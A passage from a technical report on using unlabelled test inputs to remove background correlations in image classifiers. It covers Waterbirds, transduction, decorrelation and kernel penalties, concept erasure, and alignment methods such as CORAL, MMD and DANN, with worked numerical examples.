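# Training on unlabelled test inputs to remove background correlations: methods, assumptions and leakage risks

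## What does it mean to train on unlabelled test inputs?

Training on unlabelled test inputs is a machine learning technique for classifiers that must work on data unlike the labelled data they learn from. The developer of an image classifier normally trains it on labelled pictures and keeps the test pictures aside until the end. With this technique, the developer also trains it on the test pictures, but without their labels. These pictures still show the conditions the classifier will meet, such as how bright the images are and how often a lake or a forest stands behind an animal. One use of this information is to stop the classifier from relying on the background.

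### Waterbirds

The standard demonstration of background reliance is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They took photographs from an existing bird collection, cut each bird out along its outline and pasted it onto a new scene. Gulls, pelicans, mallards and other seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and every other species counts as a landbird. The water scenes are oceans and natural lakes; the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. In the test set each kind of bird appears equally often on both. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the resulting counts:

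| Bird and background | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |

A rule that ignores the bird and labels an image "waterbird" whenever there is water classifies 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly (95%), but exactly half of the 5,794 test images. Real networks use the bird to some extent, but a conventionally trained one still had only 60.0% accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background, compared with an average of 97.3% when each combination is weighted by its share of the training set.

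*AIM* (2025) describes a harsher 100% variant, in which every training waterbird is on water and every training landbird is on land. No labelled image shows a bird against the opposite background, so the training labels give a model no basis for choosing between the bird and the background as a cue.

Waterbirds illustrates the terms used later. The *class label* is the answer to be predicted, waterbird or landbird. The *source data* are the labelled examples used for training, here 4,795 pictures. The *target inputs* are the test pictures without their class labels. A *domain label* identifies where an input comes from (training or test set, which camera, which hospital, which type of background), not its class. A domain label that names the background, such as "land" or "water", is a *background label*. A *group* is one combination of class and background, so Waterbirds has four.

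A *core feature* is a property, such as bill shape, whose relation to the class is the same in source and target. A *spurious correlation* is a link between background and class that holds in the source data but changes or vanishes in the target. Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the target. If 95% of the waterbirds in the test set were also on water, using the background would be a good strategy.

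Class proportions can also differ between training and test data. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) treats Waterbirds as a source and a target that differ in both the background association and the proportion of landbirds to waterbirds. In the counts above, though, landbirds make up 77% of the training set and 78% of the test set, so nearly all of the change is in the backgrounds.

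### Transduction and induction

The idea of using test inputs before predicting on them is decades older than Waterbirds and goes back to Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory. He distinguished estimating a function everywhere from estimating its values at a given list of points. In the mid-1990s, as he recounts in *Noninductive Methods of Inference* (2006), he named the first inductive inference and the second transductive inference. On Waterbirds, an inductive learner would build a rule for any bird photograph and then apply it to the 5,794 test pictures, while a transductive learner would predict the labels of those pictures directly.

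Vapnik preferred to predict the labels of the given test inputs directly, without first estimating a general function, when only those labels are needed. His maxim was "do not solve a more general problem as an intermediate step". Chapelle, Vapnik and Weston explain the reason in *Transductive Inference for Estimating Values of Functions* (1999). Estimating a function means estimating its value at every point of a continuum, and a limited training sample may not be enough for that when only a few hundred values are needed.

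The unlabelled points help because there are finitely many of them. Rules that give the same answer on every training and test point can be treated as one rule here, so the candidate rules reduce to a finite number of labellings, which the learner can rank without test labels. Vapnik's main criterion for ranking them is the margin, the width of the empty gap between the two classes. The learner looks for a labelling that fits the training labels and leaves a wide gap between the classes across all the points, labelled and unlabelled. If the test points fall into two clusters, the boundary then tends to run between them rather than through one.

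Vapnik reports that in a drug-discovery competition with 1,909 training and 634 test compounds, the inductive version of his method reached 74.5% accuracy and the transductive version 82.3%. Chapelle and colleagues found that the error of their transductive regression fell as the number of test inputs grew, whereas the size of the test set makes no difference to an inductive method. Both results come from the people who proposed the idea, on problems they chose. In lecture slides for *Advanced Machine Learning*, Mohri calls transduction a seemingly more favourable scenario than induction and asks whether a learner can provably benefit from it.

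Vapnik's argument is also difficult to apply to backgrounds because it assumes that training and test inputs come from the same distribution, and Waterbirds is built so that they don't. The test inputs therefore also provide information about how the two distributions differ. Training on labelled data from one distribution (the source) and unlabelled inputs from a different one (the target) is called *unsupervised domain adaptation*. *Unsupervised Transductive Domain Adaptation* (Sener, Song and colleagues, 2016) explicitly combines this with transduction. Its algorithm alternates between estimating class labels for the target inputs and relearning a measure of similarity between source and target images, so that each step can correct the other.

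The word "transductive" is now used more loosely than it once was. Most neural networks trained this way are still general functions that can be run on new photographs. Wang, Meng and Breckon, in *On Fine-Tuned Deep Features for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, call the problem transductive simply because the test inputs are available during training. Following that usage, this report calls a method *transductive* if it is meant for the particular test inputs it was trained on and *inductive* if it is meant for inputs it was not trained on.

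The same training algorithm can serve either aim, and the difference shows in how researchers split the data. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) adds unlabelled images to WILDS, a set of realistic tasks, and keeps every unlabelled target image separate from the images used for scoring. A good score is therefore evidence that the network works on new pictures from the same hospital or farm, not only on pictures it has already processed.

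### Who has which data, and when

Unsupervised domain adaptation is one of several methods for handling test data whose distribution differs from that of the training data. These methods differ mainly in what data the developer has at each stage.

| Setting | Labelled source data | Unlabelled target inputs | When the model is fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised training | Yes | Not used | Before testing |
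| Domain generalisation | Yes, usually from several domains | Not available | Before testing |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | Yes | Yes, alongside the source data | Before predictions on the target |
| Test-time adaptation | Usually no, only the trained model | Yes | Again at test time |

Ordinary supervised training assumes that test data will resemble training data. Domain generalisation drops that assumption, but the developer sees no data from the target domain. As Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz explain in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), the developer has labelled data from several domains, such as photographs from several cameras, and must assume that whatever stays constant across them will also hold in the next one. A developer who has unlabelled target inputs can replace part of that assumption with observation, but then aims only to do well on that target. *Semantic-aware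 Random Convolution and Source Matching for Domain Generalization* (2025), a paper on medical images, stresses that domain generalisation is by design not limited to a target known in advance.

The difference between the last two rows is easiest to see in the losses, the quantities that training drives down. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues set them side by side in *Tent* (2020). Domain adaptation minimises a sum,

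L(source inputs, source class labels) + L(source inputs, target inputs).

The first term rewards correct answers on the source. The second compares the source and target inputs without class labels, and a penalty on background information fits naturally there. Pure test-time adaptation has only L(target inputs). Tent, the method in that paper, makes the network's predictions on each batch of test images more confident by adjusting less than 1% of its parameters. This is a doubtful way to remove background correlations, because a network that relies on the background can be confidently wrong, and raising its confidence does not specify which cue to drop.

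Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues also found cases where having the source data matters a great deal. A network trained on handwritten digits and tested on photographed house numbers had an error rate of 71.3%. Tent raised it to 79.8%, while a method trained on both sets together lowered it to 38.7%. In the easier direction, training on house numbers and testing on handwritten digits, Tent cut the error rate from 18.2% to 8.2%, but the best joint method reached 0.6%. *Semantic-aware Random Convolution* points out that test-time methods also lack a reliable signal for when to stop updating, because they have no labels.

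Several methods fall between the pure cases. Test-time training adds a label-free task to the original training, then continues with that task on the test inputs. *When Test-Time Adaptation Meets Self-Supervised Models* (2025) lists source-free domain adaptation as starting from a model trained on the source and continuing on target inputs alone. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023), Liang, He and Tan count source-free domain adaptation as a form of test-time adaptation. They sort the whole field by whether the test data arrive as a complete dataset that the model can revisit, as a single batch, or as a stream of batches that the model sees once each. A method that compares source features with target features needs both sets at once, so it belongs with unsupervised domain adaptation proper.

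### When target inputs exist before predictions are due

All this requires having the test inputs early enough to train on them. Sometimes that is possible, as when an ecologist leaves automatic cameras in a forest, collects the memory cards at the end of the season and wants to know which species appear in the photographs. The set of photographs is fixed, and nobody needs an answer until training is finished. The ecologist can train a model on labelled photographs from older sites together with all the unlabelled new ones, then use the model to label the new ones.

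Unlabelled camera-trap pictures are plentiful. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues note that hundreds of thousands of camera traps are active worldwide and that only a small subset have labelled images. They added 819,120 unlabelled photographs from 3,215 further cameras to their benchmark. Those cameras were in neither the source nor the target set, so the photographs show a variety of sites but not the test sites. But for tumour detection they obtained about 600,000 unlabelled images from the target hospital, and for counting wheat heads they obtained nearly 9,000 from the target farms.

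In other uses, the test inputs arrive too late for training. A phone app that identifies birds has to answer at once, and its developer finished training before the user took the picture. *GeneralizeFormer* (2025) makes the broader claim that target data are usually unknown during training in real applications. Even when the test inputs are available, the data used to train the original model may not be, because companies distribute models without their source data for reasons of privacy, bandwidth or profit, and hospitals often cannot share patient images. A complete archive also becomes incomplete when the ecologist moves the cameras to a marsh, because the network will still make predictions there even though the target inputs used to train it came from the forest.

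The test pictures may not come with background labels, in which case a person or program must tag each one as land or water if a method requires it. In this setting the developer never has the test set's class labels, so using only the inputs and domain labels is not label leakage.

### A numerical example

A model with two numbers per picture is enough to show the failure exactly. Let the class c be +1 (waterbird) or −1 (landbird), and let the background b be +1 (water) or −1 (land), with each value occurring half of the time. The classifier receives b and a core feature x = c + noise, where the noise is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The feature x is like a blurred measurement of the bird, and its relationship to c is the same in the source and the target. In the source, b equals c 95% of the time, so their correlation is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. In the target, b equals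 c half of the time, so their correlation is 0.

The best possible classifier for the source adds the log-odds that x and the background b each give for c = +1 over c = −1. They can be added because the noise in x is independent of the background. Since x follows a bell curve centred on +1 or −1, depending on c, it contributes 2x. The background contributes b × ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94b. The classifier should therefore answer +1 when 2x + 2.94b is positive, which is the same as taking the sign of x + 1.47b.

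For a waterbird, x = 1 + noise. On water, the rule is right when 1 + noise + 1.47 is above zero, which happens 99.3% of the time. On land, it is right when 1 + noise − 1.47 is above zero, which happens 31.8% of the time. For landbirds, the signs and backgrounds are reversed and the percentages are the same. The source accuracy is therefore 0.95 × 99.3% + 0.05 × 31.8%, or about 96%, and the target accuracy is the plain average of the two percentages, about 66%. Predicting from the sign of x alone is right 84% of the time on any background, because it fails only when the noise exceeds 1 in the wrong direction.

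| Rule | Accuracy when b = c | Accuracy when b ≠ c | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of b | 100% | 0% | 95% | 50% |
| Sign of x + 1.47b | 99% | 32% | 96% | 66% |
| Sign of x | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |

More source data of the same kind would not help, because the sign of x + 1.47b is already the best rule for the source. A developer who compares rules by source accuracy will choose it over the sign of x, which is 12 points less accurate there. In the target, the sign of x is more accurate by 18 points, and no rule based on x and b can beat it because the background no longer carries any information about the class. The developer cannot compute the accuracies in the target column, because that requires the class labels c, and the target inputs consist only of pairs (x, b).

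## How can test inputs make features uncorrelated with the background?

In the numerical example, the target pairs (x, b) are enough to measure how strongly a score depends on the background, and the developer can add that measurement to the training loss. The usual measure is covariance, the average product of two quantities after subtracting the mean of each. A feature's covariance with the background label is positive if the feature is higher on average for water pictures than for land pictures, and zero if the two averages are equal. *Decorrelation* trains a network until its features have zero covariance with the background on the target inputs, while it still learns to classify the source pictures.

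### One training step

The network has two parts. A feature extractor φ turns a picture into a list of numbers, the features, and a classifier h turns the features into a prediction. One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw n source pictures s₁, …, sₙ with class labels c₁, …, cₙ, and m target pictures t₁, …, tₘ with background labels b₁, …, bₘ.
2. Pass all n + m pictures through the same extractor φ.
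3. Apply h to the source features and compute the average classification loss ℓ, which is high when the predictions disagree with the class labels.
4. On the target features only, compute the covariance of each feature with the background label: v = (1/m) Σⱼ (φ(tⱼ) − φ̄)(bⱼ − b̄), where the bars denote averages over the target pictures.
5. Add the squared length of v, multiplied by a chosen weight λ, to the classification loss.
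6. Adjust φ and h slightly in the direction that lowers the sum, and start again with new pictures.

The full objective is therefore

J(φ, h) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(h(φ(sᵢ)), cᵢ) + λ‖v‖².

Class labels enter only the first term, and only for source pictures. Source pictures don't need background labels, which enter only the second term. If there are more than two backgrounds, bⱼ becomes a list with a 1 for the right background and 0 elsewhere, v becomes a table of covariances, and the penalty is the sum of the squared entries of v.

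If the extractor divides every feature by 10 and the classifier multiplies its weights by 10, the predictions stay the same but the penalty falls to a hundredth of its value. Rescaling each feature to unit variance before computing v prevents this, because v then consists of correlations. Large target batches also help, because they reduce sampling noise. In a batch of 64 target pictures, a feature unrelated to the background still shows a typical correlation of about 0.125 (1/√64), compared with 0.013 over all 5,794 Waterbirds test pictures. Once squared, these chance correlations produce a positive penalty even when there is no real correlation to remove.

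### Why the source loss has to stay

The penalty alone has a trivial solution, which is to output the same features for every picture. Constant features have zero covariance with the background, but also with the class. The source loss rules this solution out, because a classifier can't use constant features to separate waterbirds from landbirds.

Other methods use different rewards to rule out constant features. *Learning Domain-Invariant Subspace using Domain Features and Independence Maximization* (Yan, Kou and Zhang, 2016) introduced an early method that includes unlabelled test samples in such a penalty. Yan, Kou and Zhang worked mainly on chemical sensors, whose readings differ between devices and drift over time, and they used "background" to mean the device and the time of a measurement. Their algorithm maximizes the features' independence from the background while rewarding large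 variance, which constant features lack. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) instead requires that a second network can rebuild the original input from the features plus the erased label. Both rewards preserve information in general, whereas the source loss preserves information that helps distinguish the classes.

In the numerical example, a score s = αx + βb has covariance β with b on the target, because x and b are unrelated there and b has variance 1. The objective is therefore the source loss plus λβ². The best score for the source, 2x + 2.94b, has a penalty of 8.7λ. As λ grows, β shrinks towards zero and the rule approaches the sign of x. A partial reduction gives most of the benefit. Cutting the weight of b relative to x from 1.47 to 0.5 raises target accuracy from 66% to 81%, and cutting it to zero raises accuracy to 84%.

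Because the source and target share the weights α and β, the restriction on the target also applies to the source. A deep network is less constrained. If it can tell source pictures from target pictures, for example by their brightness, it could in principle use the background on source pictures and output constants on target pictures. Its source loss would then be low and its penalty zero, but its target predictions would be worthless. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that a separate technique, making source and target features look alike, often aligns backgrounds instead of core features.

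### Why the covariance comes from the target inputs

Computing the penalty on source pictures with background labels, instead of on the test set, can produce a classifier that depends on the background. In the numerical example, source pictures with water mostly show waterbirds, so x averages +0.9 on water and −0.9 on land, even though x measures only the bird. The covariance of αx + βb with b is therefore 0.9α + β. Setting it to zero requires β = −0.9α, so the classifier becomes the sign of x − 0.9b.

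This rule overcorrects, classifying 97% of waterbirds on land correctly but only 54% of those on water. The table also includes a penalty computed on a pool of equal numbers of source and target pictures, in which the correlation between class and background is 0.45.

| Covariance is zero on | Resulting rule | Accuracy when b = c | Accuracy when b ≠ c | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
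| Source | Sign of x − 0.9b | 54% | 97% | 56% | 76% |
| Both, pooled | Sign of x − 0.45b | 71% | 93% | 72% | 82% |
| Target | Sign of x | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |

Even the source penalty improves target accuracy from 66% to 76%, but it reverses the background preference instead of removing it and discards useful information about the bird. The target penalty avoids this because class and background are unrelated in the target. If they were correlated there too, the target penalty would also overcorrect. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) analyses the same kind of shift, where the correlation is present in the source but absent in the target.

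*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of the source result. Suppose a score separates the classes by the same distance d on both backgrounds, and let β now stand for the difference between the backgrounds in their share of positive cases. If the score has the same overall mean on both backgrounds, it must contain an offset of −βd between them. In the example, waterbirds make up 95% of cases on water and 5% on land, so β = 0.9. The class averages of x are +1 and −1, so d = 2 and the offset is −1.8, which equals the change in −0.9b from land to water.

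They also measured the effect on 19,237 chest X-rays from one hospital. The class was pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the attribute to remove was a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat it. About 88% of images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. A linear classifier for pneumothorax had an AUROC of 0.907 on the original features and 0.731 after a linear method removed their covariance with the tube. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Pneumothorax cases with a tube, the counterpart of waterbirds on water, became harder to detect than those without.

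### Repairing the source instead

Background correlations can also be removed without target inputs. *Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021) reweights the source pictures so that class and background become unrelated, then applies both the classification loss and a background penalty to the weighted data. Each picture gets the weight P(class) × P(background) / P(class and background). In the numerical example, pictures with b = c get weight 0.53 and pictures with b ≠ c get weight 10. The weighted covariance between x and b is then zero, and the penalty gives the sign of x.

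They tested this on chest X-rays with pneumonia as the class and the patient's sex as the shortcut. In the training data, 90% of the women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. Their penalty compares the whole distribution of features between the sexes.

| Training method | AUROC, test data like the training data | AUROC, sex unrelated to pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| No background penalty or reweighting | 0.71 | 0.62 |
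| Penalty without reweighting | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Reweighting without penalty | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Reweighting and penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The unweighted penalty produced a classifier that performed similarly on the two test sets but was mediocre on both. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) also uses approximate background labels to reweight the source data, so that a waterbird on grass counts for more than one on a beach.

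A developer can also remove the background's effect separately within each class. Among source waterbirds, x has the same average on water and on land, so the covariance of αx + βb with b is 0.19β. Setting this to zero makes β zero, and the classifier again uses only the sign of x. He and colleagues tried this on the pneumothorax images and recovered most of the lost performance, reaching an AUROC of 0.865. This method requires class labels, so a developer can use it on the source data but not on the target data.

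Both repairs depend on the rare groups. Waterbirds has 56 training pictures of waterbirds on land, and the weighting formula counts each 14.7 times, so a few odd photographs can dominate. Makar and colleagues found that a within-class penalty, which they suspect is unstable with small batches, did worse than their weighted one. In the 100% variant of Waterbirds these groups are empty, so neither repair is possible. The target penalty still works in the corresponding version of the numerical example because it forces β to zero, so that only x can reduce the source loss.

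### The same result as a projection

If the background is labelled ±1, its covariance with a feature is proportional to the difference between the feature's mean on water and its mean on land. Removing the direction of the line between the average feature vector for water and the average for land therefore makes the features uncorrelated with the background.

With the features (x, b), the target means are (0, 1) for water and (0, −1) for land. Their difference, (0, 2), points along b, so removing that direction leaves x. In the source, the means are (0.9, 1) for water and (−0.9, −1) for land, and their difference, (1.8, 2), mixes bird and background. Up to scale, x − 0.9b is the only linear score that doesn't change along this direction.

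The penalty limits a linear score's background weight even if it leaves a small difference between the score's means on the two backgrounds. Makar and colleagues show that if those means differ by at most τ, the score's weight along the line between the background means is at most τ divided by the length of that line. In the target, that length is 2, so a difference of 0.2 allows a background weight of at most 0.1.

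### LEACE: linear erasure in one calculation

When the extractor is fixed, a formula can replace gradual training on the penalty. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, gives one that removes the covariance completely while changing the features as little as possible in mean squared distance. The formula first rescales the features so that they have equal variance in every direction, then projects out the directions that covary with the label, and finally undoes the rescaling.

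In the numerical example, the formula simplifies to predicting each feature from b with a straight-line fit and subtracting the prediction. This turns (x, b) into (x, 0) when the line is fitted on the target, but into (x − 0.9b, 0) when it is fitted on the source, so the developer still has to fit on the right data even though the formula is exact. To use the method transductively, the developer fits the map on target features and their background labels, applies it to both source and target features, and trains a linear classifier on the mapped source features.

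*LEACE* proves that three conditions are equivalent: every feature has zero covariance with the label, the average features are the same for every label value, and no linear predictor of the label has a lower expected loss than a constant guess under any convex loss, including the one usually used to train classifiers.

The guarantee holds exactly only on the pictures used to fit the map, and it covers only linear predictors. He and colleagues tested both limits on photographs of faces, erasing one attribute at a time, such as high cheekbones, from the features of four networks. On new photographs, linear classifiers recovered the erased attribute with an average AUROC of 0.538 to 0.554, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, while small neural networks recovered it with an average of 0.863 to 0.903.

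### How uncorrelated features can still reveal the background

For example, suppose the extractor outputs two features, x and the product xb. On the target, x has zero covariance with b. The covariance of xb with b is also zero, because b² = 1 makes it equal to the average of x, which is zero. The penalty is therefore zero, and LEACE fitted on the target leaves both features unchanged.

Yet the two features together determine the background. They have the same sign on water and opposite signs on land, so a classifier can recover b by multiplying them. It can then compute x + 1.47b, the best rule for the source, which brings target accuracy back to 66%. Training on the source loss would favour this rule because it has 96% accuracy on the source.

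A purely linear classifier on top of x and xb can't do this. Placing a linear classifier after the penalty doesn't fully solve the problem either, because scores can have the same mean on both backgrounds and still lead to different decisions. Suppose the score is +1 on 90% of water pictures and −9 on the rest, and −1 on 90% of land pictures and +9 on the rest. Both means are zero, but the sign of the score still matches the background 90% of the time.

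### Kernel penalties

The remedy is to penalise every kind of dependence, including dependence that involves combinations of features. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) extends squared covariance to do this, as *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains. Ordinary covariance measures linear relationships between the features and the label, whereas HSIC passes both through a large family of smooth functions and adds up the squared covariances between the results.

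The calculation never handles those functions one by one. It uses a kernel, a formula for how similar two items are. A common choice for features z and z′ is exp(−‖z − z′‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical features and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width σ. For a batch of m pictures, let K be the table of feature similarities between all pairs, L the table of background similarities, and H the matrix that subtracts averages. The estimate is then

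HSIC = (1/m²) trace(KHLH).

It is large when pictures with similar features tend to share a background. In the training objective it simply replaces ‖v‖².

With a suitable kernel, such as the one above, HSIC over the whole population is zero only if features and background are statistically independent. If they are independent, nothing computed from the features contains information about the background, however complicated the classifier. On the target, with σ = 1 and bb′ as the background kernel, HSIC is zero for x alone but 0.076 for the pair (x, xb), so the penalty detects a dependence that covariance misses.

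The kernel width matters a great deal, as Yan and colleagues also point out. With σ = 10, the kernel gives all the feature pairs in the example nearly the same value, and HSIC for (x, xb) drops to 0.0004. A developer who chose that width could think the dependence was gone when it was still almost total. The guarantee also applies to the population, while training uses only finite batches.

Independence is a stronger requirement than zero covariance, so requiring it does not remove the need for target inputs. Simai and colleagues prove that their method can remove a label perfectly while keeping everything else, but the proof assumes that the rest is independent of the label. The kind of bird violates that assumption in the source data, where it is correlated with the background. Akbari and colleagues erased the dialect group of messages while trying to keep their sentiment. The erasure destroyed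 more sentiment information as they skewed the sample further towards happy messages in one dialect and sad messages in the other.

### A second network that predicts the background

The adversarial version replaces the formula with a second network, the adversary, which predicts the background from the target features. Training adjusts the adversary to predict the background well and adjusts the extractor in the opposite direction, so that the prediction gets worse. The extractor and classifier therefore minimise

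source loss − λ × (adversary's loss on the target backgrounds),

while the adversary minimises its own loss. A standard implementation is the gradient reversal layer, which sits between extractor and adversary and flips the sign of the adversary's training signal on its way back.

In theory, this also makes the features independent of the background. If the adversary is always the best possible predictor and still can do no better than guess from how common each background is, the features contain no information about the background. Real training doesn't reliably meet either condition. When an adversary performs at chance, the background information may be gone, or the adversary may be unable to find it. For example, a linear adversary given x and xb would perform at chance from the start.

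The proper check is to freeze the extractor and train new classifiers of various kinds to predict the background from its features. Akbari and colleagues ran an equivalent test for gender and race in text features, comparing their HSIC method with five earlier ones, including an adversarial one. On features from a language model tuned to the task, new classifiers still beat chance by 12 to 14 percentage points, depending on the dataset, after the best earlier method, but did no better than about chance after the HSIC method. Akbari and colleagues designed both the method and the comparison, so the comparison may favour their method. However, the earlier methods' incomplete removal is consistent with previous findings about adversarial training, which they and Simai and colleagues cite.

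A sensible order is to start with covariance, which takes little compute and has no kernel width to choose, then test whether a nonlinear classifier can predict the background from the trained features. If it can, HSIC is the better-justified next step.

### Where background labels come from

Metadata is the easiest source of background labels. A fixed camera photographs the same scene repeatedly, so the camera's number can serve as a background label without anyone looking at the pictures. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), a paper on identifying British wildlife, cites evidence that classifiers learn to exploit these repeated backgrounds. However, a species may live near only some of the cameras, so camera and class can be correlated in the target data.

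Where metadata are missing, people can tag pictures as land or water, which takes less expertise than naming the bird. They may not have to tag many. With 400 tagged target pictures in the numerical example, the estimated covariance between x and b is typically off by 0.07, and the resulting rule, the sign of x plus or minus 0.07b, has 84% accuracy. Estimating a direction among hundreds of features takes more data. In the pneumothorax study by He and colleagues, within-class removal worked less well for images without a pneumothorax, where the method estimated a direction among 768 features using about 100 images with a tube.

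A segmentation program, which assigns each pixel to a category such as road or sky, can automate the tagging. *Quantifying Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (Son, Almutairi and Kusari, 2024) used segmentation labels to locate background regions in street scenes and switch off a detector's features there. Removing the road hurt vehicle detection much more than removing the sky did, especially for small vehicles. In one simulated scene, a detector found three of four vehicles in the normal image but only one when the road was masked. Segmentation labels can therefore also help a developer work out which background needs a penalty.

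Labelling errors do less harm if they are random than if they depend on the bird. If a program mislabels 10% of target backgrounds regardless of the bird, every measured covariance with the background shrinks by a fifth, but a covariance of zero stays at zero, so the rule is still the sign of x. Suppose instead that in half of the pictures the program bases its label on the bird rather than the scene, and labels the background "water" for every waterbird among them. Requiring zero covariance with these labels then gives the sign of x − b, which has 74% accuracy on the target.

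### Target pictures that contain only background

Sometimes the target pictures available for training contain no object. Wind and heat trigger camera traps, so a new site produces empty pictures long before it produces enough pictures of animals. The numerical example suggests that these empty pictures could be useful. If x is pure noise in an empty picture, the covariance of αx + βb with b is β, and the penalty again leads to classifying by the sign of x. This would hold even if birds and backgrounds were correlated in the target, because an empty picture has no class. However, a real network's features may respond differently to a background when a bird is in front of it.

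Yu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Free Domain Adaptive Object Detection*, built a method for this situation, with labelled source pictures and only empty target pictures. It trains a detector, which both locates and names objects, and adds three terms to the usual source loss:

- An adversary predicts whether an averaged background feature comes from the source or the target, and the extractor learns to make the two indistinguishable.
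- A second term keeps the direction from background to each kind of source object the same for both backgrounds.
- A third preserves the similarities between classes found in a detector trained on the source alone, so that the adversary's pressure does not merge the classes.

They tested on pictures that did contain objects. Scores are mean average precision, a measure of detection quality from 0 to 100.

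| Change from source to target | Source only | Adversarial alignment | Self-training | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day to night, simulated driving | 44.7 | 47.6 | 21.5 | 54.8 |
| Visible light to infrared, wildlife | 42.5 | 43.4 | 8.0 | 49.4 |
| One scanner maker to another, lung nodules | 39.1 | 38.1 | 8.9 | 45.5 |

The alignment column shows results for an established method that compares whole images and individual objects across domains. When the target images contain no objects, this method can match source animals to target scenery. Self-training, in which the detector learns from its own predictions on target images, did far worse because every detection in an empty image was false. In the driving test, the background adversary alone accounted for 4.2 of the 10.1 points gained, and the other two terms accounted for the rest.

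These benchmarks change the lighting or the sensor but not which objects appear with which scenery, and the adversary predicts whether an image is from the source or the target, not whether its background is land or water. The gains therefore show that empty target images can help a detector adapt to new conditions, but these tests have not yet shown that such images can remove a learned correlation between waterbirds and water.

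## Does making training and test features look alike do the same job?

Decorrelation needs a background label for every target picture, whereas *alignment* needs only a domain label, "training" or "test", which every developer already has. Alignment trains the extractor until the source features, taken as a whole, have the same distribution as the target features. A classifier that works on the source features is then expected to work on the target features too. In the numerical example, though, the background's distribution matches across the two sets just as well as the bird's does, so alignment can't be relied on to do the same job as decorrelation.

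Alignment methods typically minimise the source classification loss plus λ times a distance between source and target features. They differ mainly in how they measure that distance.

### CORAL: matching covariances

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares how the features vary together. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, add this penalty to the training of a deep network:

CORAL loss = ‖C_S − C_T‖² / 4d².

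C_S is the table of covariances between all pairs of features on a batch of source pictures, C_T is the same table for target pictures, d is the number of features, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Constant features would also make this penalty zero, so Sun and Saenko keep the source loss. They choose λ so that the two losses are about equal at the end of training. In one of their tests, the distance between the covariances was at least 100 times larger without the penalty.

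In the numerical example, x has variance 2 and b has variance 1 in both domains, but their covariance is 0.9 in the source and 0 in the target. An extractor that outputs both features therefore has a CORAL loss of 2 × 0.9² / 16, or about 0.10. An extractor that outputs only x or only b has a loss of zero.

*Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) describes an earlier version that leaves the extractor unchanged and applies a linear transformation to the source features before training the classifier. The transformation first removes the source covariances and then introduces those of the target. On the pairs (x, b), a logistic classifier trained this way predicts the sign of x + 1.27b on the target, instead of x + 1.47b. Target accuracy rises only from 66% to 69%, because the transformation corrects the covariance between x and b but leaves the link between b and the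 class in the source labels.

Two sets of features can have the same covariances but different averages or differently shaped distributions.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole distributions. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) defines it as the largest difference between a function's averages on the two distributions, over all functions in a certain smooth family. In effect, one looks for a smooth function that is high on source features and low on target features. If even the best such function has nearly the same average on both sets, the sets are alike. *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample Problem* (2008) explains that the family must be rich enough that MMD is zero only when the distributions are equal, but restricted enough that a moderate sample gives a good estimate.

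With a kernel k, the search over functions reduces to a formula:

MMD² = average k(s, s′) + average k(t, t′) − 2 × average k(s, t),

where s and s′ are features of source pictures and t and t′ are features of target pictures. The distance is zero when pictures are as similar across domains as within them. It is closely related to HSIC, the kernel measure of dependence. If the batch contains equal numbers of source and target pictures and the label is +1 for one domain and −1 for the other, HSIC between features and domain is a quarter of MMD². Decorrelation with HSIC thus compares water pictures with land pictures inside the target, while MMD alignment compares the source with the target.

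Long, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks*, penalise MMD in each of the last three layers of an image network, since later layers depend more on the particular dataset. They combine several kernels because a single badly chosen one can miss a difference between the domains. They estimate MMD from groups of four images, two from each domain, so that computing time grows in proportion to the number of images rather than its square.

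For the pair (x, b) in the numerical example, a Gaussian kernel of width 1 gives MMD² = 0.049. For x alone or b alone, MMD² is zero with any kernel.

### DANN: a network that tries to tell source from target

The domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN, measures the distance with a classifier. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, use three parts: a feature extractor, a label predictor that outputs the class, and a domain classifier that predicts whether a picture comes from the source or the target. Training looks for a balance point of

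class loss on source − λ × (domain loss on source + domain loss on target).

The extractor and label predictor lower this quantity, and the domain classifier raises it by getting better at its own task. One training step goes as follows:

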